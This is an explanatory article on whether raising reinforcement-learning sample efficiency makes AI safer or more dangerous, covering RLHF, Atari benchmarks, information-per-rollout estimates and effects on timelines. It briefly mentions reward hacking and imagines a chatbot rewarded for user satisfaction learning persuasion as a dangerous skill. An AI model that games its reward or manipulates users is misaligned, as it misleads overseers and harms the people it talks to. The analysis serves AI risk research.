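# Does improving sample efficiency in reinforcement learning make AI systems safer or more dangerous?

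## What does sample efficiency mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score, and changes its behaviour to score higher next time. Engineers have used RL to build programs that play Go and to control robots, and it is now a standard late stage in training chatbots and coding agents. Its best-known weakness is that it usually needs a very large number of trials. Sample efficiency is how few samples of experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

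Many researchers work on raising sample efficiency, mostly to make training cheaper. Its effect on the risks of AI is less clear. When a system needs fewer trials to learn, people have less to supervise, but developers can also build a capable system sooner and for less money. Which effect matters more depends partly on what counts as a sample and what is being compared.

### A thermostat that learns

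Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains RL with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment, the thermostat reads the temperature and takes one of two actions, turning the heater on or off. It gets a reward of 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that turns a reading into an action. In larger systems, the policy is a neural network.

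Before training, the thermostat turns the heat on and off at random, so the room swings between hot and cold. Sometimes this happens to keep the room near 70 degrees, which earns a reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. One complete attempt, such as a day of heating, is called an episode, though people who work on language models usually call it a rollout. After enough episodes, the policy turns the heat on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

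The random flipping is a crude form of exploration, which means trying actions to find out what they do. Whitney (2021), in *Techniques for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, splits RL into collecting data through exploration and working out a good policy from that data. Inefficiency in either process means more samples are needed. A thermostat that never leaves the heater on overnight doesn't learn what effect that has, and one that has tried it but learned little from the data will have to try it again.

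### Samples needed to reach a level

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines sample efficiency as 1/N, where N is the number of samples a learner needs to reach a given score on a given task. Whitney more formally defines an algorithm's sample complexity as the expected number of steps before it produces an ε-optimal policy, which is one whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The definition uses an expected number because luck in exploration makes the count vary between runs of the same algorithm.

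Suppose two thermostats learn as follows, with performance as the share of the day on which the room is within 2 degrees of the target:

| Episodes of training | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 55% |
| 50 | 60% | 90% |
| 200 | 90% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 96% |

At a performance level L of 90%, learner A needs 200 episodes and learner B needs 50, so B is four times as sample-efficient. At 96%, B has no advantage on these readings. A claim that one method is "four times as efficient" therefore means little without the performance level used for the comparison.

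One can also compare scores after a fixed number of samples. After 50 episodes, for example, B scores 90% and A scores 60%. Dorner calls this the dual approach but prefers to hold performance constant, because twice as many samples has a clear meaning, which twice the score often lacks. Papers use both approaches. *AltNet* (2025), a paper on simulated control tasks, uses the dual approach, reporting average reward after 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 steps.

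### Rewards for language models

A thermostat's reward is easy to write down. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way around the problem. It starts from a language model that has been through pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Lambert describes three steps from there:

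1. Developers train the model to follow instructions.
2. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict how highly people would rate an output.
3. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and RL shifts the language model towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

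In the standard form of the second step, the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. In the third step, each episode consists of one prompt and one answer. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for this kind of training, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the RL stage.

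People give their judgements once, and the reward model can then score any number of new outputs, so the number of human labels and the number of rollouts can vary independently. But the reward model only estimates what people think, which makes reward hacking possible, where a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

For some tasks, an automatic check can replace the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes these verifiable rewards, in which a program receives the prompt and the answer and, in the simplest case, returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The program might compare a number with a known solution or run a test suite on code. No person has to judge each rollout, though someone still has to supply the problems and the checks.

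### What counts as one sample

If the thermostat decides every ten minutes, a one-day episode contains 144 environment steps, and learner B's 50 episodes contain 7,200. Whitney counts steps, while Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, count complete trials. Work on mathematical reasoning often counts distinct problems, regardless of how many times the model attempts each, and in RLHF the scarce unit is the human judgement. The cost of these units varies enormously. A step in a video game costs almost nothing, but as Gou and colleagues point out, one trial of a proposed battery material may require laboratory synthesis, and one trial of a legal analysis may require a qualified lawyer to read it.

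A method can use fewer samples of one kind by using more of another. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on school arithmetic problems with a verifiable reward, and had it attempt each problem either 5 or 64 times per update. With 64 attempts, accuracy rose faster per problem seen. With 5, the model reached comparable accuracy using a fraction of the computation, and both settings peaked at about the same accuracy. Which setting is more efficient therefore depends on whether problems or the computation for attempts is in shorter supply.

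In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a single mathematics problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same result as training on a set of 1,209 problems. But the algorithm sampled that one problem 1,024 times at every training step for well over a thousand steps, or more than a million attempts in total. There are other reasons to doubt that the model learned mathematics from a single example. The untrained model could already do nearly every step of the problem, and Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain, and most of it for some training problems, to the model learning to format its answers properly. They also found their best-known problem by first training on the whole set, although many others worked nearly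 as well.

### Samples against computation

Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level, and it can fall while sample efficiency rises. The most direct way to save samples is to store past experience and train on it again and again. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured the exchange on simulated control tasks. Write σ for the number of training updates per new sample. The data D that a learner needs for a fixed level of performance then follows

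D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

where β and α are constants fitted to the task and D_min is a floor that no amount of reuse gets below. Computation grows with the total number of updates, σ × D(σ), and with the size of the network and of the batch of data in each update. Rybkin and colleagues found that it rises as σ rises.

If D_min = 100,000 steps, β = 400,000 and α = 1, and the network and batch size stay fixed, a learner making one update per step needs 500,000 steps and 500,000 updates. With eight updates per step, it needs 150,000 steps and 1.2 million updates, which is 70% fewer samples but 2.4 times the computation. Reusing samples also has a practical limit. In the *AltNet* experiments, a standard control algorithm did better with eight updates per step than with one, but much worse with 32.

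Language models complicate the trade-off between samples and computation, because generating each long answer (a rollout) token by token itself takes heavy computation. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) note in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that the policy changes with every update, so the usual practice is to generate new rollouts instead of reusing old ones. Replaying old rollouts could save both samples and computation, since, as *ReFlow* (2026) argues, more reuse directly lowers the demand for new ones. But old rollouts come from an older policy and can upset training. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) found no consistent gain from simple replay with GRPO, a common RL algorithm for language models. A version that chose which rollouts to repeat did better. At equal training computation, it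 was 0.75 percentage points ahead in average accuracy after seeing 86% as many prompts. The margin is small, but it shows that the usual trade-off between saving samples and saving computation does not always hold.

### Where efficiency comes from

Besides reusing past experience, a learner can build a model of its environment and practise in it. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) describes this as a way to reduce the number of real samples needed. Both approaches rely on computation. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019), an Atari player trained on 100,000 real interactions by replaying 3.2 million stored samples, while a rival method with a comparable number of real interactions drew 15.2 million samples from a learned model.

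Prior knowledge is another source of sample efficiency, and for language models probably the largest. The thermostat begins from random flips, whereas RLHF begins from a pre-trained model that can already write. A learner can also choose more informative trials by trying what it is unsure of instead of repeating what it knows. Denser feedback helps too, because error messages and test results during a long task carry much more information than a single pass or fail at the end. Gou and colleagues let an agent read the record of its earlier attempts, including such messages, and then trained the resulting improvement into its weights. On the software tasks it had practised, the agent outscored ordinary RL with 9.6 times fewer trials.

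### Equal ability and equal budget

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) offers a simple model of how greater data efficiency affects a system. If f(d) is the performance a system reaches with an amount of data d, a more efficient learner can be represented as f(a × d), with a greater than 1, as if each sample counted a times. The more efficient learner needs less data to reach any given performance (the access effect) and performs better with any given amount of data (the performance effect). *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) applies the same two effects to computation.

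Each effect suggests a different way to compare the safety of an efficient and an inefficient learner. In an equal-ability comparison, both have reached the same level of skill. In an equal-budget comparison, both have used the same number of samples or spent the same amount of money, and the efficient one is more capable.

A company might train an agent to find and repair security flaws in software. With its old method, the agent needs 10,000 episodes to learn to handle routine flaws, and staff have time to read the transcripts of 1,000. A new method is ten times as efficient. If the company trains the new agent to equal ability, it needs only 1,000 episodes and staff read them all. The agent is as skilled as before and better supervised, so the efficiency gain seems to improve safety. If the company instead trains with an equal budget of 10,000 episodes, staff still read one in ten, but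 the agent reaches the level the old one would have reached after 100,000. If an agent at that level can also write working attacks on the flaws it finds, the efficiency gain has made the system more dangerous without improving supervision.

The algorithm is the same in both cases, but the company uses the saving differently. The record from games suggests that developers tend to put it into more training. Dorner found that the largest Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion while sample efficiency was improving. But game frames cost little, and a developer whose samples are hours of a lawyer's time may well stop adding them sooner.

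It also matters whether the equal budget is measured in samples or in money. Rybkin and colleagues write the total budget as C + δD, where C is computation, D is data and δ is the price of a sample relative to computation. In the worked example above, the learner with eight updates per step saves 350,000 samples but uses 700,000 extra updates. If a sample costs less than two updates, this learner is the more expensive of the two and ends up behind at equal spending. The equal-budget worry is strongest where samples are expensive, as with robots, laboratory work and expert judgement.

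The only output of Tucker and colleagues' model is performance, so both comparisons leave out the agents' aims. Two agents that repair flaws equally well may have different aims, and a method that teaches the skill in a tenth of the episodes may or may not be as quick at teaching an agent to use it the way the company wants.

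## How sample-efficient is reinforcement learning today?

Researchers have tracked sample efficiency most closely on Atari games, where programs start with no knowledge of the game and environment steps are easy to count. The best programs now need several hundred times less play than those of 2015. Language models are harder to judge because they learn very little from each rollout, but have so much knowledge from pre-training that a little practice can greatly change their performance.

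### Two hours of Atari

DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, learned dozens of Atari games using only the screen and the score, and reached roughly human level on many of them. It practised each game for 200 million frames, or about 925 hours according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

The standard test of sample efficiency, Atari 100k, allows far less. A program gets 100,000 environment steps on each of 26 games. A step lasts four frames, so this comes to just under two hours of play, about as much practice as the professional tester had before setting the human scores. Researchers then convert each result to a human-normalised score:

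(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random button presses score 0% and the human tester scores 100%. Every program gets the same number of steps, so the test compares their scores for the same number of samples.

Before 2021, the best median across the 26 games was about 40%. Ye and colleagues' program, EfficientZero, reached a median of 109% and a mean of 194%. DQN reached similar scores, a median of 96% and a mean of 220%, after 200 million frames, which is 500 times as much data as EfficientZero used.

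EfficientZero learns a model of the game and, before each move, uses it to search through possible sequences of moves. Its design comes from MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program that scored a median of 23% with the same two hours of play. MuZero learns its model from signals such as the reward, which is a single number and often zero. EfficientZero also compares the game state its model predicted with the state that followed, across hundreds of numbers at every step. Without this comparison, its median score fell from 109% to 34%.

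Another change was to predict the total reward over the next few moves instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stays still will miss the ball, but hard to predict the exact frame. Removing this change cut the median to 55%. To correct for the age of its stored games, EfficientZero also uses fewer of the recorded rewards from older ones and estimates the rest with a fresh search by the current policy. Without this correction, the median was 84%.

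*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, BBF, that got a similar result with no search and no model of the game. BBF's interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs so that a few huge scores can't dominate, was 104.5%, against 102% for EfficientZero.

BBF saves samples mainly by reusing them. It makes eight training updates per environment step, where DQN made one update every four steps. So much repetition normally makes a network fit its earliest experience too closely. BBF counters this by periodically resetting its weights, the last layers completely and the earlier ones halfway to random values. These resets and several other adjustments also let it benefit from a much larger network. When Schwarzer and colleagues only enlarged the network of an older program, its performance collapsed. BBF's main advance was in compute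 efficiency, since a run took about ten hours on half a graphics processor (GPU), while EfficientZero needed 8.5 hours on four GPUs plus about 512 ordinary processor cores.

Results vary widely between games, which the averages don't show. BBF beat the human tester on 12 of the 26 games. In Breakout, it scored 371 points to the tester's 30.5, a human-normalised score of about 1,280%. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, the tester scored 69,571 and BBF scored 40.5, barely more than random play. These programs do best in games with quick, frequent rewards and worst in games where a player must explore for a long time before earning any.

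Researchers who tune their methods on the same 26 games for years may also produce methods that suit only those games. Schwarzer and colleagues checked for this by running BBF on 29 other Atari games. These were harder, but BBF still roughly matched DQN on them with 500 times less data.

### Records since 2023

Scores have risen more slowly since then. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reached a mean of 243% and a median of 129%, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named it as the record holder. Many newer programs score much lower. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a median of 71% for a program that learns from a model of the game but doesn't search through moves. The method in *NASDAQ* (2026) has an interquartile mean of 42%, less than half of BBF's. But *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value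 Dynamics* (2026) claims a higher median and interquartile mean than any other method in its comparison, including BBF.

Further gains can require much more computation. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks and averaged their estimates of how good each move was. At two updates per step, this raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96% but took about eight times the computation. A single network similar in size to the ensemble scored only 72% and took 14 times the computation of the original. Both scored below the 104.5% that BBF gets with eight updates per step.

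| Program | Year | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, after 200 million frames | 2015 | 220% | 96% | – |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% | 102% |
| BBF, eight updates per step | 2023 | 225% | 92% | 104.5% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% | – |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 157% | 71% | – |
| Five BBF networks, two updates per step | 2026 | – | – | 96% |

Minecraft is a harder test than Atari because each game has a new, randomly generated world and finding a diamond requires a long series of tasks. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find one. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds without human examples or a planned sequence of easier tasks. Every copy its developers trained found a diamond within 100 million environment steps.

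Its successor, Dreamer 4, did so without playing the game at all during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it learned to simulate Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside the simulation. It outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned from recordings, with 100 times less data. Dreamer 4 needed no samples if a sample is an environment step, but it did need the recorded experience of human players, and its developers trained the networks on between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips.

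### How much a rollout can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord works out how much information each kind of training gives a language model. He measures information in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers.

Pre-training shows the model the correct token after every prediction. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. But a model that has already learned a lot can guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that it gets about 3 bits from each token for most of pre-training. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters, which can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, and that it was trained on about 10^13 tokens. That also gives 3 bits per token. OpenAI did not publish the parameter or token count, and Ord is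 a little surprised at how well the two estimates agree.

A pass-or-fail verifiable reward gives at most 1 bit of information for a complete answer. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, so Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an episode. Agents that work on long tasks use far more. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 model 16 million tokens per task, and Ord guesses that the model wrote about 1 million of them.

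| Training | Tokens per signal | Most information per token | Pre-training's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pre-training | 1 | about 3 bits | – |
| RL on long mathematical answers | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times |
| RL on long agent tasks | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits | 3,000,000 times |

Ord summarizes the difference as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. This factor describes compute efficiency, since computation grows with the number of tokens. Per episode, RL provides at most 1 bit of information, however long the answer is.

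The number of bits per token also falls during training, because models learn to write longer answers. In DeepSeek's published training run, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of episodes completed, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the number of episodes. A developer who uses 100 times as much computation then gets only 10 times as many episodes, and at most 10 times as many bits.

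### Pass rates

A pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit only when both results are equally likely. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, makes this point with the formula for the information in a yes-or-no result. If p is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, then the average information per attempt is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Each term multiplies the probability of a result by how surprising that result is. At a pass rate of 0.001, a success would provide about 10 bits, but 999 in 1,000 attempts fail, and an expected failure provides almost no information. A learner that sees the correct answer, as in pre-training, gets −log₂ p bits instead, which is largest when the learner is weakest.

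| Pass rate | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 |

Patel adds that a model has a low pass rate for most of its training from untrained to good. Research on how performance grows with computation suggests that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about as much computation as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and RL would learn almost nothing per attempt for nearly all of the training.

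Learning at low pass rates is also erratic. The GRPO algorithm has the model attempt a problem several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than their average. If all the attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. At a pass rate of 0.001, 64 attempts will all fail about 94% of the time.

Developers therefore use RL after pre-training has raised the pass rate, and choose problems that the model solves some of the time. Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves get this balance automatically, because an equal opponent wins about half the games. Very high pass rates cause the same difficulty as low ones. At 99%, an attempt again provides only 0.081 bits, so removing the last few errors is slow.

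### Why so few bits can be enough

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord notes that a model may fall short of them in either kind of training. Developers can raise the limit by giving marks for partial success, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few extra bits. Some bits are also worth more than others, since whether an answer was right nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board matters very little. Ord still thinks a ratio near a million has practical effects. He expects RL to greatly deepen the skills developers choose to train, but to bring less of the broad improvement that came from pre-training.

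Experience with language models suggests that how useful each bit of information is matters a great deal. RL can take a pre-trained model from barely managing a type of task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes produces a clear gain within ten. A possible reason is that a pass-or-fail reward concerns only success, while next-token prediction spreads its bits over everything in a text, including names, phrasing and style, so the small part that bears on solving a problem gets lost among the rest.

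Developers can test this by training a model to imitate its own successful answers token by token. The model then gets far more bits per answer but tends to improve less than it does with RL, which suggests that the number of bits isn't what matters most. The explanation is still speculative, and it applies only to a model that is already close to having the skill. A few thousand bits may be enough to make a model check its arithmetic, but they could not teach it English. Programs that play Atari games have to learn even what a ball is from their own experience, which may be why RL looks so much less sample-efficient there than in language models.

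### Gains in language models

Training on a single problem is consistent with this, because the rewards carry very little information from which to learn mathematics. Wang and colleagues ran about a million attempts, and each reward carried at most 1 bit, so the total was at most about a million bits. Late pre-training provides that much in about 330,000 tokens, the length of two or three novels. The true total must be lower, because a reward carries a full bit only when the pass rate is one half, and the pass rate did not stay there.

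*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the result to other subjects. Training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and an artificial problem that combined several disciplines worked better than any natural one. Either problem worked better than training on larger datasets. Since the mathematics problem contains no biology, the model must have known the biology already. The result is good evidence of how little new material it takes to bring out existing knowledge, but much weaker evidence of how fast a model can learn something new.

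Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of rollouts instead, with a method they call GEPA, which improves the model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. A language model reads a few rollouts, including any error messages, describes what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. GEPA then keeps the prompts that do best on different problems and repeats the process. In their experiments, it did better than GRPO on average with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. A large saving is plausible because GEPA uses error messages, but the improvement has to fit in a prompt, which can't hold everything that weights can. Neither approach reduces the need for human labels; doing that requires different methods.

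A method that learns quickly may also stop improving sooner. This tradeoff arises in BBF, which estimates how good a move is by adding up the rewards over a number of steps that follow. Counting more steps makes learning faster, but performance levels off at a worse result than with fewer steps. BBF therefore starts with ten steps after each reset and reduces the number to three.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) separated speed from final level for language models in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the pass rate R after an amount of computation C to the curve

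R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation that brings the model halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two methods both start at 20%, with B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway after 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 70% and gets halfway after 4,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the fast method leads by 40% to 30%. After 100,000, it trails by about 60% to 68%.

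Khatri and colleagues found that many popular design choices, such as how to normalise rewards or in what order to present problems, mainly affect how fast performance improves and leave its eventual limit about the same. Their curves plot performance against computation, so they do not directly measure sample efficiency. But the same caution applies to samples, since a method that leads early in training can end up behind.

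### The gap between people and machines

People still seem to learn from much less experience than any of these systems. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to about a million times as many. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's whole life so far as training data, self-driving companies have needed at least a thousand times more. How far this gap can close affects how soon powerful systems arrive, but people disagree about how much of it is real.

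The main objection is that these comparisons match experienced people against algorithms that start with no experience. Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much experience helps by disguising objects such as ladders, keys and monsters in a simple platform game. People finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than twenty to finish the disguised version, because they could no longer rely on what they already knew about such objects.

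Counting only words also leaves out most of what a child takes in. The retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second, and a child is awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12, which makes 2 × 10^15 bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, holds less than a tenth of that. Patel replies that people who are blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, so the extra visual data can't be what makes human learning efficient. This is a strong reply to the claim that people simply have more data, but it is less convincing for the driving example, because years of seeing and moving clearly help people learn to drive.

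Evolution could be another hidden source of training for people. Patel points out that the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes with 1–2% coding for proteins, is far too small to store a trained network. He accepts that evolution may have found good settings for the brain and good goals for it to learn from. But that would mean people have a better way of learning, which he believes machines lack.

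The brain is also much larger than today's models, and larger models need less data. Patel calculates how far this could go from a formula that researchers fitted to language models in 2022, in the study known as Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters, D its number of training tokens, and E the error that no model can avoid. A and B are constants, and α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28. If a developer splits computation optimally between N and D, the parameter term is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, but he estimates the gap at thousands to millions. The formula describes one family of models, so it shows only that making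 the same kind of model larger would not close the gap.

Patel's most telling argument is about pre-trained models. For each new professional skill, he writes, developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes, and the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice. This comparison is much fairer because both learners start with plenty of background knowledge. It still may not show how little data a model needs. One trained model can serve millions of users, so developers have had more reason to buy data than to economise on it.

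Pre-trained models can also learn very quickly within a single conversation. A model that reads the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool can often use the tool correctly straight away. But its weights don't change, so it has to read the documentation again next time. Nobody has yet built a general learner that could take in 16 years of ordinary experience and then learn to drive in 20 hours. Prior experience probably accounts for much of the million-fold figure, but some of the gap remains even in a fair comparison.

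### Better learning or better data

Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers have given them more and better data. He cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research group, that openly available models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors can get data by collecting a public model's answers but can't see how it was trained, so data must explain most of the improvement. This argument is suggestive at best, since training methods also spread through published papers and people who change jobs.

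One could settle the question by varying the data and the algorithm separately. Suppose last year's algorithm needed 10,000 tasks from last year's collection to reach a pass rate of 60%, and this year's algorithm needs 2,000 tasks from a new collection, a fivefold reduction. If last year's algorithm reaches 60% with 2,500 of the new tasks, the better data accounts for a factor of 4 and the better algorithm for a factor of 1.25. Both algorithms would have to start from the same pre-trained model, because a newer model may already have seen similar tasks. The test tasks would also have to be new.

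The Atari results meet most of these conditions. The games and the number of steps are fixed and the programs start untrained, so the rise in the median from about 40% to 109% reflects better learning. GEPA's saving in rollouts also counts, as long as both methods use the same model and tasks. The single-problem results are weaker evidence because the models already had much of the ability before training. For language models, the most convincing advance would be a model that learned an unfamiliar job from the few dozen worked examples a new employee gets, and could still do it a month later.

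## Would better sample efficiency bring powerful AI sooner, and to more developers?

A model that could learn an unfamiliar job from a few dozen examples would pick up many skills sooner than one that needs thousands. How much sooner depends on how long the examples take to gather. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem in seconds, so a shortage of trials rarely holds up work in that field. An engineering project may last a month, and physical processes limit how fast a laboratory experiment or a robot's attempt at a repair can run. In these fields, the number of trials a learner needs can determine when a system is built, or whether anyone builds it.

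### How much time fewer trials save

Suppose a company takes ten months to develop an agent and spends three of them gathering experience. The other seven go on designing tasks, fixing faults, running computations and testing. If a new method needs a tenth of the experience, the three months shrink to about nine days, and the whole project takes 7.3 months. In general, if s is the share of development time spent gathering experience and k is the gain in sample efficiency, then

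speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

For this company, s = 0.3 and k = 10, which gives a speed-up of only 1.37. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

| Share of time spent gathering experience | Gain of 2 | Gain of 10 | Unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
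| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

In this equal-ability comparison, a large gain in efficiency matters a lot only when gathering experience takes up most of the time.

The share s measures elapsed time, which may not fall when the number of trials does. A laboratory that tests 100 battery materials side by side for three months would save a lot of bench space but no time if its learner needed only ten of them. It finishes sooner only if the learner needs fewer rounds of testing, each building on the results of the last. The new method can also slow down the rest of the work, since reusing samples takes extra computation. If that made the company's other seven months of work take 50% longer, the project would take 10.8 months, longer than before.

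The formula's most serious omission is skills that were impractical to train before. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 trials to learn to manage month-long engineering projects, and each trial costs $20,000. Training costs $200 million and takes more than eight years with 100 projects running at a time. With a tenfold gain in sample efficiency, it costs $20 million and takes ten months. The formula would count this as at most a tenfold speed-up. But few companies would start an eight-year training run, so in practice the agent would be built only with the gain. Sample efficiency probably affects the arrival of powerful AI most through long, expensive tasks like this one.

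### From two hours of Atari to years of work

After EfficientZero matched a human tester with two hours of play, some people thought that long tasks would soon be feasible. Their estimate starts by dividing the two hours into about 1,000 clips of seven seconds each. They then assume that a dangerous skill also takes 1,000 examples, each lasting 20,000 hours, which is twice as long as people typically spend mastering anything. The total is 20 million hours, or ten million times as much practice as EfficientZero had.

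In the estimate, EfficientZero runs for one day on $10,000 of hardware. If hardware became 100 times cheaper, a company that spent $10 billion on it and ran it for 100 days would have ten billion times as much computation. That would be enough for the extra practice, with a factor of 1,000 left over for a bigger network.

The computation may well be enough, but the estimate assumes that a 20,000-hour example teaches as much as a seven-second one. In seven seconds of Pong, it's fairly clear which move lost the ball, but any of thousands of decisions could explain the result of 20,000 hours of work. Atari programs already do worst when rewards are rare. Real experience would also take longer to collect. A computer can run Atari faster than real time, but 1,000 real projects of 20,000 hours each would take more than two years even if they all ran at once.

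The estimate is more plausible for skills that a company can train its AI in by having it practise on many people. The owner of a popular chatbot could let it talk to a million users for several months and reward it for their satisfaction at the end. Each conversation would cost little, and they would all run at once. The argument requires this to work for only one dangerous skill, and persuasion seems a much better candidate than running a laboratory.

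### Has reinforcement learning become too expensive?

Toby Ord, who calculated how few bits of information RL gets from each episode, expects powerful AI to take longer because RL also makes poor use of extra computation. His evidence comes mainly from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation for RL raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times as much to think about each answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take roughly 10,000 times the computation, and OpenAI's chart for its next model, o3, fits this estimate.

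Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training computation as the one before. Ord estimates that matching the improvement from each of these increases would take about 1,000 times as much thinking or 1,000,000 times as much RL. Companies could afford early increases in RL because they started from so little. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought leading companies were probably close to this point.

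Better sample efficiency would undo part of Ord's argument. If a new method needed a tenth as many rollouts, and each took the same computation, a developer could get the benefit of a tenfold increase in computation without using any more. By Ord's figures, this would add about 15 percentage points on AIME in the middle of the range. It would also provide one of the six tenfold increases needed for an improvement the size of a GPT generation. But the next improvement of the same size would again take ten times as much computation. To cancel the slowdown, researchers would need to keep finding better methods, or find one that gains more from each tenfold increase. A method that saved rollouts by using more computation on each one might not help at all.

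Ord's evidence is also limited. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis of the o1 chart, so he had to infer the amounts of computation, and other companies have published little that could confirm the pattern. Models have continued to improve since he wrote. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a 16-point rise from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This suggests that the large amount of computation RL requires has not stopped progress, although the index can't show how much of the rise came from RL.

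### Waiting for the real world

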